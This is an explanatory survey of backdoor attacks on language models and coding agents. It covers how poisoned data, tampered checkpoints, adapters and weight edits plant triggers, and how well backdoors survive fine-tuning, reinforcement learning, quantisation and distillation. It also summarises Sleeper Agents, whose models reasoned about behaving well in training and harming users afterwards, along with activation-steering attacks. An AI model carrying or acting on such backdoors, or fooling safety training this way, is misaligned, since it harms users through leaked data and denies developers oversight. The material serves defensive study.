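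Companies that build coding agents often start with other people's models and datasets. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on the post-training supply chain, identifies poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways an attacker can get such an agent to run malicious code. The result is the same as in Hu's experiment, but the attacker doesn't need to influence pretraining. A developer who starts from a clean base model can still introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on someone else's data.

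Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. This weakening affects requests in general and doesn't depend on a trigger, so it isn't a backdoor.

### Preference data

An item of preference data is usually a prompt and two answers, with a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred. DPO trains the model directly on these pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In other systems, the developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

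An attacker could write some of these answers or change the labels, for example after being hired to compare answers. Changing labels doesn't require writing any text or knowing how the model works. If the developer uses a reward model, the attacker's influence is less direct, because the reward model must first learn to score the target behaviour highly when the trigger is present. The language model must then produce that behaviour during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for it.

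Souly and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr, who used poisoned human feedback to create a trigger that made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Hu and colleagues group such attacks with attacks on fine-tuning data because both require access to a part of the pipeline that ordinary web contributors can't reach.

### A checkpoint from a third party

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls all its weights and can train it on anything without having to pass someone else's data checks. They also don't need to know who will download it. Knowing what the victim will do with the model can still help. Kurita and colleagues found that their simplest attack became much weaker when the victim fine-tuned on different reviews.

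The publisher can also test the backdoor before releasing the model, whereas someone who poisons web text has to accept whatever the developer's training run produces. That is a considerable disadvantage, given how much the results varied between Hu's runs.

A LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, can also hold a backdoor. Li and colleagues treat adapter sharing as a separate kind of access, because the attacker only has to upload an adapter and wait for other people to combine it with their own models. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research in which backdoored adapters spread as users merged them with other adapters and uploaded the results. Someone could then receive the backdoor from a person who didn't know it was there. The same paper describes a different attack, in which a tampered pretrained model captures the private data that its next owner uses for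 fine-tuning.

Sites that host models have responded to malicious uploads with scanners and with file formats that cannot contain executable code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that these measures deal only with what happens when a computer loads the file, so they don't stop backdoors.

### Editing the stored weights

An attacker who can read and overwrite a checkpoint can add a backdoor without retraining the model or having access to its training data. They must work out which weights to change, so they need to know more about the model than someone who poisons a dataset. PoisonGPT is a copy of an open-weight model that was edited this way and then uploaded. An intruder on a company's servers could instead replace the file the company already uses, and its customers would see no new download that might make them suspicious.

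Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern open-weight ones. But a newer technique, Lazarus, backdoored a capable agent by changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units inside the network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Lazarus needs no retraining, although Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents could detect the edit.

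How a backdoor got in also affects how far back a developer has to go to find a clean copy of the model. If someone edited the stored file, any checkpoint saved before the edit is unaffected. If the pretraining text was poisoned, every checkpoint saved after the model trained on that text may contain the backdoor, and training a new model on the same text could plant it again.

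## Whether a backdoor survives later changes to the model

Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint on their own examples, train it further with reinforcement learning, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each step changes the weights that hold a backdoor, so it may weaken or remove the backdoor even if the developer doesn't know there is one. In published experiments, attack success rates after clean fine-tuning range from 0% to 100%.

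### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the model's error on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the target behaviour never comes up, so training doesn't directly penalise it. A model that would leak a password on seeing the trigger can fit these examples just as well as one that wouldn't. Training on them can still affect the backdoor as a side effect, because the model uses many of the same weights for other inputs.

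Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this side effect as a formula. Their backdoor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target behaviour when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Clean training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the clean loss, the error on the clean examples. To a first approximation,

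backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before it − *η* (*b* · *c*)

Here *η* is the step size, *b* is the gradient of the backdoor loss and *c* is the gradient of the clean loss. The relation holds for any behaviour stored in the weights, including steering written into them.

In an invented model with two weights, the backdoor gradient is (2, 1), the step size is 0.01, and the backdoor loss starts at 0.105, which corresponds to a 90% probability of the target behaviour. The table shows one training step for each of three sets of clean examples.

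| Clean gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Backdoor loss after the step | Probability of target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0.105 | 90.0% |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | 0.155 | 85.6% |
| (3, −1) | 5 | 0.055 | 94.6% |

If the dot product is zero, clean training improves the model on the clean task and leaves the backdoor as strong as it was. If it is negative, clean training also weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. This may have happened in Hu's experiments, where one backdoor became much more effective after clean fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

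The formula describes a single small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and both gradients change along the way. The loss also differs from the attack success rate. A model that always outputs its most probable continuation can keep producing the target behaviour while the probability of that behaviour falls, then stop abruptly when another continuation becomes more probable.

Zhan and colleagues measured the two gradients in three backdoored coding models before fine-tuning them. The dot product was negative in all three, so the formula predicted that clean training would at first weaken the backdoors.

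### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. Its first author, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, explained the work on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove a harmful behaviour already in a model. An attacker might have planted the behaviour, or the model might have learned during training to behave well only while being tested. They did not examine how likely either case is.

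The researchers started with a version of the Claude model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They gave it one of two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt set the date in one year and code with exploitable flaws when it set the date in the next. The second made the model tell users that it hated them when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use. Without the tag, it answered normally.

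Hubinger and colleagues planted each backdoor in three ways. Some models learned only the behaviour, which Hubinger considers closest to an ordinary poisoning attack. Others also learned to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, including plans to behave well during training and cause harm afterwards. The third group, called distilled models, learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out their reasoning first.

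The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. For the code backdoor, the training prompts always gave the earlier year. The reward system gave low scores to code with security flaws, but the training prompts did not trigger such code. According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that this training could not affect behaviour in the later year, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over.

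The largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest ones lost it easily, so neither group was entirely right. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model couldn't keep track of the reasoning, so training removed it, while a large model could use the reasoning to keep following the backdoor behavior. The distilled models kept the backdoor at least as well as the scratchpad models, so it could persist without a written plan.

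#### Adversarial training

The team expected one method, adversarial training, to work. It involves finding inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising the model for its responses to them. For the simpler backdoor, the team collected prompts that provoked the hostile reply without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was now in public use and had a good opportunity to misbehave. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the training prompts.

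The models learned to answer the false prompts politely. When the real tag was present, all three kinds of model gave the hostile reply 100% of the time, both before and after adversarial training.

The scratchpads suggest why. Early in training, the models treated a false prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should wait for the real one. The other models had no scratchpad, and Hubinger says he doesn't know what happened inside them.

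Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, found it odd that a single tag could block the effect of fine-tuning, since fine-tuning in English often changes a model's behaviour in Japanese. Hubinger suggested that a narrow, clear-cut trigger may isolate a behaviour more than a change of language does, but he considers the question open.

The gradient explanation accounts for part of the result. None of the adversarial prompts contained the real trigger, so the training penalised only false triggering. It lowered the false triggering rate but didn't change the attack success rate. *Sleeper Agents* therefore doesn't show that a backdoor can survive training on its actual trigger. But developers who run adversarial training usually don't know the trigger, and the model will look better in tests afterwards. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a dangerous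 false impression of safety.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers made five versions with the hostile-reply backdoor, all of which gave that reply to every triggered prompt. They then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on pirate-style answers to the same prompts.

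| Model | Distilled from a reasoning model? | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Yes | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion weights | No | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion weights, different training algorithm | Yes | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | Backdoor remains | Backdoor mostly gone |
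| 8 billion weights | No | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains |

Helpful answers were close to what the models already produced on clean prompts. The researchers suspect that training the models to talk like pirates, by contrast, changed their responses to every kind of input, including triggered ones, and so displaced the hostile reply. When they later trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, which showed that pirate training had suppressed it without removing it from the weights. Pirate training also reduced the models' scores on general tests by a fair amount. The researchers think further training would recover most of that loss without reviving the backdoor, but they did not try it.

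In some runs of clean training, the hostile replies disappeared early on, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't find the cause or predict which runs would do this, so a test that finds no backdoor halfway through training is weak evidence that the finished model has none.

Two of the replication's results conflict with the original study. First, distilled models retained the backdoor less well than the others, whereas Hubinger's team had found that they retained it at least as well as models that reasoned in a scratchpad. The original distilled models may have been trained on more copies of the hostile phrase, which could explain the difference. Second, the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small model, whereas the original study had found that backdoors persisted better in larger ones. The original team compared model sizes only for reinforcement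 learning, while the replication used supervised fine-tuning, so the two findings on size may both be correct.

Other researchers had already tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training. They used models with about 13 billion weights and planted the behaviour with fewer examples than the original study. The replication team used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoor from each of three models made by other people, with little loss of ability. They concluded that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

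Whether a backdoor survives safety fine-tuning also depends on its trigger. Research by Sara Price and colleagues, described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used news headlines from after the model's training data ended as the trigger. Safety fine-tuning worked well against these backdoors but poorly against ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger of their models. A headline trigger requires the model to distinguish past events from future ones, and the two could be told apart from its activations with about 90% accuracy.

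A small personal project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the hostile-reply backdoor in four models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples. The rate of hostile replies to triggered prompts fell from at least 95% to under 1%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the fine-tuning examples included triggered prompts with good answers, which Anthropic's safety training did not. The project concluded that models of this size are too simple to resist, but its training penalised the backdoor directly, so the result would be expected whatever the size of the model. The result does show that a backdoor is much easier to remove for someone who knows the trigger.

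Without that knowledge, a backdoor is difficult to remove even deliberately. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that existing defences often failed to suppress unknown backdoors without making the model less useful. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, call complete removal an unsolved problem.

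### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a company takes someone else's model and trains it to fix software. They used three open-weight coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a short comment in the code the model was reading, and the target behaviour was to issue a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

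The developer in this scenario fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successfully completed software tasks, then trains it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. The model gets the highest reward for solving a task and partial credit for an answer close to the correct one. The attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do but hasn't seen the developer's data. Zhan and colleagues measured the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

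| Weights | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the weakening of the backdoor, as expected from the negative dot products, and reinforcement learning caused almost none. One percentage point is a single test input, so the small differences in the last column are not meaningful. Even the 20% is imprecise, because with 100 inputs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

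Zhan and colleagues also tested placing the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. The success rate of the 30-billion-weight model then rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the other two models stayed at 2% and 0%. They can't explain the increase and don't know whether it would happen again.

The backdoor survived better when the attacker's and the developer's examples could come from the same software tasks. In an earlier round of experiments with such overlap, the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-weight model was still 40% after fine-tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning, compared with 49% and 55% in the 3-billion-weight model. Some overlap is plausible because public collections of coding tasks are a common source of training data. The backdoor also survived better, at all three model sizes, when the attacker strengthened it before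 releasing the model.

The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, but only 20 afterwards. This makes the attack look less practical, because a developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have noticed that something was wrong. The attack also assumes that the developer doesn't download the original instead.

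#### More clean training

Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model to see whether the remaining 20% would disappear. Roughly doubling the training on the same 5,000 records brought the rate down to 17%. From about that point, further training on the same records left the rate at 16%, while training instead on 4,871 records the model had not seen reduced it to 2%.

The plateau fits the gradient explanation. As a model learns a set of examples, its errors on them shrink, the clean gradient shrinks too, and each step changes the weights less. New examples produce larger errors and so larger changes. But the fresh records were of failed attempts at tasks, and training on them lasted longer, so the comparison doesn't prove that their novelty caused the difference. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish whether the model still performed its tasks well afterwards.

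#### Agents that kept almost all of their backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors survived much better. Their agents handled customer-service requests or browsed websites, and the backdoor was meant to make them send the user's private information to the attacker. After the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for web browsing. The clean examples for the web agents even came from the dataset the researchers had poisoned earlier, with the poison removed.

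This agrees with an older result. In *BadAgent* (2024), attack success rates also remained above 90% after clean fine-tuning.

The difference from Zhan's 7% to 20% probably has several causes. The two studies differed in the agents' work, the target behaviours and the clean data. In the customer-service experiment, only 70 of the 5,000 examples in the largest clean dataset came from the kind of task used in the final test. The rest taught general use of software tools. Training on less relevant examples may have disturbed the backdoor less. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

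Both studies found that backdoors survive reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

No trigger appeared in these tasks, so the agent never leaked anything during training. Even if one had, the reward might not have discouraged leaking. An agent can send out a customer's address and still process the refund correctly, and a reward that checks only the refund would give it full marks. A reward for completing the task would penalise more disruptive behaviour, provided the trigger appeared in training. When Boisvert and colleagues made triggered web agents go to the attacker's website, the agents completed only 5% of their tasks.

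### Why a small residue matters

After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Zhan's 7-billion-weight agent still issued the attacker's command on 2 of 100 inputs when the trigger came at the earliest point. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, as they did for Hu's agents. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 2% of the time, that chance is 50% after about 34 attempts and 87% after 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At 7%, the lowest rate in Zhan's main test, it exceeds 99.9% after 100 attempts. One success may be enough if the command uploads passwords, because the owner can't take them back.

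Real attempts may not be independent. Zhan's models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating an identical input would give an identical result. The 2% is a rate across different situations, and the calculation assumes that each attempt is a new situation drawn at random from a similar mix. If the agent repeatedly meets the trigger in much the same situation, 100 attempts may add little to the first. Hu's results showed this kind of clustering.

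The same arithmetic limits what a defender can learn from testing. Even a defender who knew the trigger and tried it in 100 random situations would have a 13% chance of missing a backdoor that works 2% of the time. Zhan and colleagues measured a rate of 0% for their smallest model, also on 100 inputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Quantisation

Many users run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight coarsely. The rounding uses no training examples. A backdoor survives if the rounding errors are too small, or too scattered, to break the link between trigger and behaviour.

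In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), attack success rates stayed above 90% at every level of quantisation tested and above 99% at 8 bits. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested backdoors in models that process both images and text, and the results varied more. Some backdoors survived intact. In other cases, quantisation removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. One content filter began to label every input safe. Whether a backdoor survives evidently doesn't depend on the number of bits alone. In a model that reads text from images, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits and not at all at 8 bits, although 8-bit rounding is finer.

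*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) tested how quantisation affects a different kind of weight change in two small language models. The attacker had altered the weights so that the models complied with harmful requests in general, without a trigger, so these were not backdoors. Standard 8-bit quantisation hardly changed the attack success rates, which went from 84.9% to 84.3% in one model and from 86.8% to 89.3% in the other. Quantising to 4 bits lowered them to 39.6% and 62.3%, so both models still often complied.

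Quantisation can also activate a backdoor. An attacker can prepare a checkpoint that behaves normally at full precision and responds to the trigger only after someone quantises it. In *AGENTQ* (2026), such backdoors in agents succeeded more than 76% of the time after quantisation, in every combination of model and task. A developer who tests only the full-precision checkpoint could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the quantised copy they release.

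*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found this kind of attack less dependable. The attack often failed when the user chose a different quantisation method from the one the attacker had prepared for. Even before quantisation, the altered language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a drop that a strict acceptance test might catch. The experiments covered only small models.

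### Merging and distillation

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Averaging a backdoored model with the clean model it came from halves every change the attacker made to the weights. Whether the halved changes still produce the target behaviour depends on how strong the backdoor was, and the success rate does not necessarily fall by half. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that merging can even spread backdoors between LoRA adapters. Merging is therefore not a dependable way to remove them.

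In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the training examples. If the trigger never appears in the inputs the teacher is given to produce those examples, none of them show the target behaviour, and the student can't copy it directly.

Boisvert and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a backdoor from a teacher that has none. The teacher carried out tasks in an environment where some web pages and tool outputs contained hidden instructions to leak the user's data. They then trained a smaller student on records of the teacher's work, including cases where it had obeyed those instructions. This training raised the rate at which the hidden instructions worked on the student from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to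 92% in web tasks. The prompt-based attack on the teacher had become a backdoor in the student's weights, triggered by the hidden instructions, so cleaning up the original web pages would not remove it.

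## What activation steering does and how long it lasts

Unlike a backdoor, activation steering leaves the weights unchanged. Its effect lasts while the program keeps steering, and can continue afterward through what the steering left in the conversation.

### The formula

To steer a model, a program adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the stream vector at one token position, *v* is the steering vector, *λ* is a number that sets the strength, and *h*′ is what the next layer receives. A negative *λ* pushes the model away from the trait instead of towards it. There is no rule for choosing the layer, the token positions or *λ*, so researchers usually try several values and keep the ones that work best.

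The most common way to find *v* is the difference of means, which Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. A researcher collects one set of texts that show a trait and another set that don't, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same layer:

*v* = average activation on texts with the trait − average activation on texts without it

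If the texts come in pairs that differ only in the trait, everything else they have in common cancels out. Otherwise *v* also picks up any systematic difference between the two sets. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The vector they got by subtracting averages pointed largely towards those topics, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). It scored 46% lower as a steering vector than one made from a balanced set. They also tested their own method, which filters out directions that other concepts share, and its score fell by 12%.

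### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's residual stream is two numbers wide, and someone wants its emails to sound more formal. Two formal emails produce the activations (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). Two casual emails produce (−2, 1) and (0, 1), which average (−1, 1). The steering vector is the formal average minus the casual average, (3, 1).

The model is about to begin a reply, and its stream vector is (−2, 1). The program steers after the last layer, which keeps the arithmetic short because the result goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The three possible first words have these entries in that matrix: (−1, 0) for "Hey", (1, 2) for "Greetings" and (2, 1) for "Pursuant". Each word's score is the dot product of its entry with the stream vector, and softmax turns the scores into the probabilities in the table.

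| *λ* | Stream vector after steering | "Hey" | "Greetings" | "Pursuant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.2% | 73.0% | 26.8% |
| 4 | (10, 5) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At a strength of 0.5, the model will probably open with "Greetings", as intended. At 4, the stream vector is far from that of any email in the example, and the model almost always picks "Pursuant", which is formal but isn't a greeting. The score for "Pursuant" rises by 7 points for each unit of *λ*, more than the scores for the other two words, so it is the highest in any context once *λ* is large enough. If the program adds the same vector at every later token, it keeps raising the scores of the same few words by the same amount, and the reply can become repetitive.

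Real models break down in a similar way. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the average coherence of one model's replies fell from 94 to 4 out of 100 when the steering was five times as strong.

The effect of a given *λ* depends on where the program adds the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 or 80, depending on the model, when steering only the last token of the prompt, but no more than 3 when steering every token.

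An effective vector can also be far larger than the changes a model makes by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models a list of worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers. They then added a vector meant to restore the correct task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B.

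Shih and colleagues measured steering's success against a reference method that copies in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. In two cases, the long vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the reference method's effect, but less than 2% once shortened to the natural length. Copying in the correct activation at only the steered layer also did almost nothing. So in these cases, steering got the right answer without recreating the state the model would normally have been in at that layer.

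### Four lifetimes

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, after which the model picks the next token. The effects of steering can last for four different lengths of time.

| Period | What carries the effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The vector in the residual stream | The pass finishes, or a later layer cancels the vector |
| Later tokens, while steering continues | A new addition at each steered token | The operator turns steering off |
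| The same conversation, after steering stops | The text already written and the cached keys and values | The operator deletes the text and the cache |
| A fresh conversation | Normally nothing | – |

### Within one forward pass

Later layers respond to an added vector by adding their own outputs to the stream, and those outputs might eventually sustain the effect without the vector. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer, let the model run through some more layers, and then subtracted the same vector, leaving in the stream whatever the layers in between had added.

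The experiment used fourteen vectors, seven for each model, on four simple word tasks. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector eliminated its task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect began to survive only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama, where the model's answer is almost fixed. For most of the pass, the effect therefore depended on the vector still being present.

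The test covered only short answers, with the vector added at the last token of the prompt. It shows that later layers depend on the vector, but it doesn't show what they do with it.

### While steering continues

A program can keep up the effect for a long time by adding the vector repeatedly. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered a small reasoning model to spend less time checking its own work, adding the vector only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko used 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, and measured the share of paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Among the 31st to 50th paragraphs of each answer, that share was 46.8% without steering, 43.1% with a random vector of the same length, and 0.0% with the steering vector. The effect was as strong in these paragraphs as at the start of the answer.

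Steering can lose influence as a conversation grows, even when it is applied at every token. *DIAL* (2026) steered a model this way through ten requests in a row. From the second request on, the model scored 0.65 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 2, than when it got the same requests separately.

Xenos and colleagues ran conversations of 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept. With a plain difference-of-means vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition. With their filtered vector, it fell from 93% to 80% because fewer replies were fluent. The filtered vector did not lose its influence, since the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%.

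Belitsky and colleagues explain that such damage can build up from small changes, because each steered token affects later ones, which the program also steers. Vitenko's program steered only 3% to 5% of tokens, which may be why its answers stayed coherent.

#### Resistance to steering

A model sometimes returns to the user's question while the program is still adding the vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models for ordinary explanations and steered them at every token towards an unrelated subject. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100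 and the second 75. The second attempt was a reasonable explanation apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and gave a better answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from two families, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count excludes replies that returned to the question without saying so, so the true recovery rate may be higher.

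The model can restart its answer just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The unsteered copy's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, versus about 50% under steering.

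The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The steered model's text after a correction got an average relevance score of 54.5. When researchers instead had the model continue an equally long on-topic passage under steering, its text scored 30.4, and with no such passage it scored 8.7. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the wording of the correction is especially helpful context, or because some process inside the model counteracts the vector.

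This resistance is weak protection against an attacker. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after straying raised its rate of explicit recovery to only 14.8% of replies. McKenzie and colleagues also used vectors for irrelevant subjects, which are easy to recognise as out of place, and did not test steering towards harmful behaviour.

### After steering stops

As in the French example, the text written under steering and its cached keys and values remain in the conversation, and either can influence what the model writes next.

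The clearest evidence that text already written can keep a steered behaviour going comes from *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steered models through single neurons. A switch of language mostly persisted after steering stopped, with a control score of 0.83 to 1.0, while another steered behaviour fell back to between 0.08 and 0.33. When given an opening in the new language without any steering, the model continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts. It did so on none of the 12 when it began from its usual opening.

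The same thing happens in conversations without steering. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how often a behaviour, such as refusing or flattering the user, recurred when a model had just shown it, and how often it stayed absent when the model had not. If the history made no difference, the two probabilities would add up to 1. Their sum averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusal. A refusal caused by steering could therefore make further refusals more likely after the steering ends.

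Brief steering can have a lasting effect. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply. It also influenced how the model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the effect reached the final answer through the written text or the altered activations.

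#### The cache as a carrier

Cache steering is a way to alter the cached values directly. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt as usual, then add one vector to the cached keys and another to the cached values at a single token position, in every layer:

*K*′ = *K* + *c*ₖ*S*ₖ and *V*′ = *V* + *c*ᵥ*S*ᵥ

*K* and *V* are the cached key and value, *S*ₖ and *S*ᵥ are steering vectors computed as a difference of means, and *c*ₖ and *c*ᵥ set their strengths. The program only has to make this change once, because every later token can attend to the altered entry.

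Belitsky and colleagues tried to make small models reason step by step. They tested six models, with 360 million to 8 billion weights, on four sets of reasoning questions. When the models always chose the most probable token, accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 5.0, so the single edit had a real but modest effect. At the start of the reply, only the cache could have carried that effect. After that, the model's own step-by-step text would have helped sustain the reasoning.

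Shih and colleagues found a stronger effect of this kind in a model they had fine-tuned to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. They altered the activation at the position of one written state but left the visible text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use what was stored at that position, which a model may not do under ordinary steering.

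Ordinary steering may have little effect on later tokens through the cache. Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran the same text through the model with and without steering. Just after a steered paragraph break, the typical token was hundreds of times more probable with steering than without. Steering could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and it changed the probability of 99.1% of them by no more than a fifth. Belitsky's method alters the cache in every layer at a position chosen for the purpose, whereas Vitenko steered one layer at scattered points and changed the cache only as a side effect. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

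### In a fresh conversation

Once the operator has turned steering off, a new conversation normally starts without its effects, but they can return. A service may carry notes from the steered conversation into the new one, or it may reuse cached values. Belitsky and colleagues point out that a service can compute the cache for a shared set of instructions once and load it for many inputs. If somebody altered that stored cache, every conversation that loaded it would start out steered until the operator rebuilt it. Someone can also write a vector's effect into the weights, which makes it as permanent as any other change to a checkpoint.

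### The Trojan Activation Attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024), which first appeared in November 2023, was an early study of activation steering as an attack. In its scenario, the attacker has white-box access to an open-weight model but lacks the resources to fine-tune it. They steer the model towards bad behaviour, then offer the steered model to others through a web service, an app or a model-sharing site.

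Wang and Shu chose four targets: truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness. Their main tests used 7-billion-weight chat models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. The table gives the results for open-ended prompts.

| Target | What they measured | Llama 2, before and after | Vicuna, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Answers both true and informative | 65.5%, 55.3% | 29.4%, 25.2% |
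| Toxicity | Toxic replies | 2.7%, 83.0% | 35.3%, 94.4% |
| Bias | Average sentiment towards groups, from −1 to 1 | 0.67, 0.23 | 0.33, 0.17 |
| Harmfulness | Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6%, 48.3% | 81.9%, 1.7% |

Toxicity changed the most, and much more than truthfulness, which fell by about 10 percentage points in each of the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

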